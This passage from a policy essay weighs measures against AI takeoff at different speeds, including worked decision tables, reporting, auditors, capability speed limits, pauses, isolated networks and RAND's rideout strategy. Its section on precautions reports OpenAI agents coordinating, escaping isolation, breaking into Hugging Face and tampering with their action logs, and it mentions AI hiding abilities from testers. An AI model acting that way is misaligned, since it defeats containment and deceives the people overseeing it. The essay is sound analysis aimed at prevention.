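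The extra weight is therefore justified for some kinds of work but not for sudden scenarios as a whole. Locking down a company's computers helps about equally at any speed of takeoff, so the lack of a second chance is a good reason to do it early. Research that depends on studying intermediate systems helps little if takeoff is too sudden to produce them.

### Irreversible choices and the cost of waiting

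Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether a society should develop a piece of wilderness. Because development can't be undone, waiting keeps both options open, which is worth something extra if people expect to learn more in the meantime.

Suppose a company wants to hand all its research over to AI. This has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 20, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. Going ahead now is worth 8 on average. But if a year's delay causes a loss of 5 and reveals for certain whether the plan is safe, waiting is worth 13 on average, because the company will go ahead only if the plan is safe.

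Whether waiting is better depends on how much the company learns. Suppose the year's tests instead catch 80% of dangerous plans and wrongly stop 30% of safe ones. Waiting is then worth only 5.6, less than going ahead at once. Most of the drop comes from the false alarms. Even with perfect tests, waiting is better only if the chance of disaster is above 5%.

A delay can also do permanent harm. Patients may die before a treatment arrives, or a less careful rival may take the lead. A government may keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. The case for waiting is strongest when the delay is short, people use it to run informative tests, and the decision to stop is easy to reverse.

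### Testing policies against many futures

In 2003 Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND set out robust decision making, a method for people who can't agree on probabilities. Analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually try to agree on the most likely future and then look for the best policy in it.

1. The decision-makers list their policies, their goals and everything they are unsure about.
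2. A computer works out how each policy does in thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again, often adding a trigger, which is a measurement that tells people when to change course.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. A revised plan started some projects early, monitored the balance of supply and demand, and added further projects if shortages looked likely. It avoided more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

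A small version for AI takeoff needs only four futures. Suppose the losses without preparation are 20 in a slow takeoff, 80 in a fast continuous one and 100 in a sudden one. Full preparation costs 10 and halves any loss. Monitoring costs 1 and triggers full preparation in a fast continuous takeoff, but gives no warning of a sudden one. A mixed policy spends 4 now on monitoring and partial preparation, which cuts any loss by a quarter, and another 7 to complete the preparation if monitoring triggers it.

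| Policy | No takeoff | Slow | Fast continuous | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Monitor, then prepare | 1 | 21 | 51 | 101 |
| Prepare partly, monitor, then finish | 4 | 19 | 51 | 79 |

Monitoring is within two points of the best policy in every column except the last, where it is slightly worse than doing nothing. A trigger works only if something measurable changes before the harm arrives, and in a sudden takeoff the first unusual measurement may come from the dangerous system itself. Monitoring can also fail in a fast continuous takeoff if preparation takes longer than the takeoff. The country then pays for preparation that doesn't help, and its loss rises from 51 to 91. This is a realistic possibility given the limits of detection.

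Probabilities are needed only at the last step, and rough estimates are often enough. If a fast continuous takeoff has a 20% chance and a slow one is ruled out, monitoring alone is best when the chance of a sudden takeoff is below about 10%, the mixed policy is best between 10% and 18%, and full preparation is best above 18%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 11% or 17% can still agree on the mixed policy.

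Lowering the trigger gives more warning but also causes more false alarms. If a monthly check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22% in a year and 70% in five years. A country that has acted on one or two false alarms may turn the alarm off.

As with any simulation, the results depend on the inputs people choose, and the computer can't test a policy against a future that nobody thought of. The main advantage of robust decision making is that people can see which assumption a policy depends on and debate that assumption.

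### Two sets of proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to know what is happening inside AI companies, to be able to slow automated research, and to prepare society for the results. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The table gives a rough judgment of how well the main measures would work at each speed of takeoff.

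| Measure | Sudden | Fast continuous | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on AI research | Little or no warning | Early warning | Useful, less urgent |
| Auditors inside companies | Can stop a system before its first use | Can follow changes closely | Useful as ordinary oversight |
| Speed limit on capability | Works only with tests before use | Gains the most time | Rarely applies |
| Isolated research networks | Help if already in place | Help | Help |
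| Emergency plans and medical defenses | Help if ready | Help if ready | Help |
| Rideout | Depends on surviving the first shock | Helps if defenses keep up | Helps |

#### Reports and auditors

Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Ord suggests reporting generation times, which would fit the same scheme. Existing laws either don't cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify which indicators to report, and voluntary reports are patchy.

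Reports reduce harm only by changing decisions. In the opening example, a better estimate within the range of 1% to 20% would change very little, because only the cheapest precaution has its threshold inside that range. Reports are worth much more if they could change the estimate a lot. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, and reports would reveal which. Without the reports, a government offered a precaution costing 10 does best to buy it, for an expected loss of 20.5. With them, it buys the precaution only if the probability is 40%, and the expected loss falls to 16. The reports are therefore worth 4.5, probably far more than they cost to write.

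Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. Auditors would be most useful where progress is gradual inside a company but looks sudden to everyone else, because they could see the progress months before a release.

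They could also help with a real jump if the law required a test of every new system before the company itself used it. The test would happen even if the trend showed no sign of a jump. But it would work only if the system couldn't do serious harm during training or hide its abilities from the testers, and neither is certain. Auditing costs more than reporting, and auditors who know a company's secrets are a security risk, so it makes sense to limit them to the companies whose AI is best at research.

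#### Speed limits and pauses

One proposal for slowing automated research is to cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a speed limit on capabilities growth. Company B in the opening example went through ten doublings in a year. A limit of one doubling a quarter would have allowed four, leaving it at 1,600 instead of 102,400 and giving everyone else far more time to study each level.

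A speed limit is much less useful against Company A, which gained nine doublings in a day. The company may not know how capable a system will be until after building it, so the limit could only prevent it from using or releasing the result. In a slow takeoff, the limit would rarely apply and would have few downsides beyond the burden of enforcement. The limit therefore helps mainly in a fast continuous takeoff, but on the evidence so far, that is the more likely of the two dangerous cases.

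The limit also needs an agreed scale of capability. On a general index, a company could stay within the limit while its AI rapidly improved at hacking, or exceed it because of a harmless leap at puzzles. Companies in other countries might ignore the limit, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop, in advance, ways to verify international agreements. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favors.

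A permanent cap would go further. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that participants at an October conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders in Berkeley were discussing limits on how intelligent models may become. A cap addresses dangerous levels of ability even if AI reaches them slowly, but people would give up the benefits of more intelligent AI. A cap is closer to the precaution that costs 30, so justifying it requires either a high probability of disaster or a much larger loss than the example assumes.

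Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments and data-center operators develop ways to pause particular research workloads. Having this ability has little downside until someone uses it. Deciding when to pause is the hard part, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is still a task for future research. Waiting for an official finding that an explosion has begun could delay the pause too long, so it would be safer to tie it to specific events, such as a failed safety test or an AI that escapes its test environment.

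#### Precautions that need no warning

Keeping automated research on isolated networks helps however fast a takeoff is, if the isolation works. It failed in one recent case, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More capable agents would presumably be harder to contain, so companies should fix these weaknesses before a jump in capability.

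Emergency plans and defenses against misuse also have to exist beforehand. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

Some of these measures are also useful without a takeoff. If a vaccine factory costs 10 and is worth 9 against ordinary epidemics, its extra cost as a precaution against AI is only 1, and the threshold falls from 20% to 2%. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive edge. If so, resilience is worth having in a slow takeoff as well.

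#### Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller borrow ideas that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to build defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Rivals would then have less to gain from attacking first, and the United States would keep its options open. The strategy fits robust decision making well because it does not depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

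The strategy is weakest in the most extreme case. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side could still strike back after an attack. If AI jumped several years ahead overnight, the side without it might have no working defense left. The strategy also deals mainly with rival states, so it offers less protection if the danger comes from the AI itself. It does not slow development, so it gains no time for safety research. It would work better alongside auditing and isolated research than as a substitute for them.

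The strategy also addresses the risk of war before any takeoff. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants played out US responses to a race for general AI. Their willingness to consider options that might help US developers but destabilize a crisis depended on how large and lasting they thought the first mover's advantage would be. A government that prepares for a sudden takeoff by racing, or by threatening rivals who might get there first, could cause a war over a jump that never comes. Emergency plans, inspections and secure networks carry much less of that risk.
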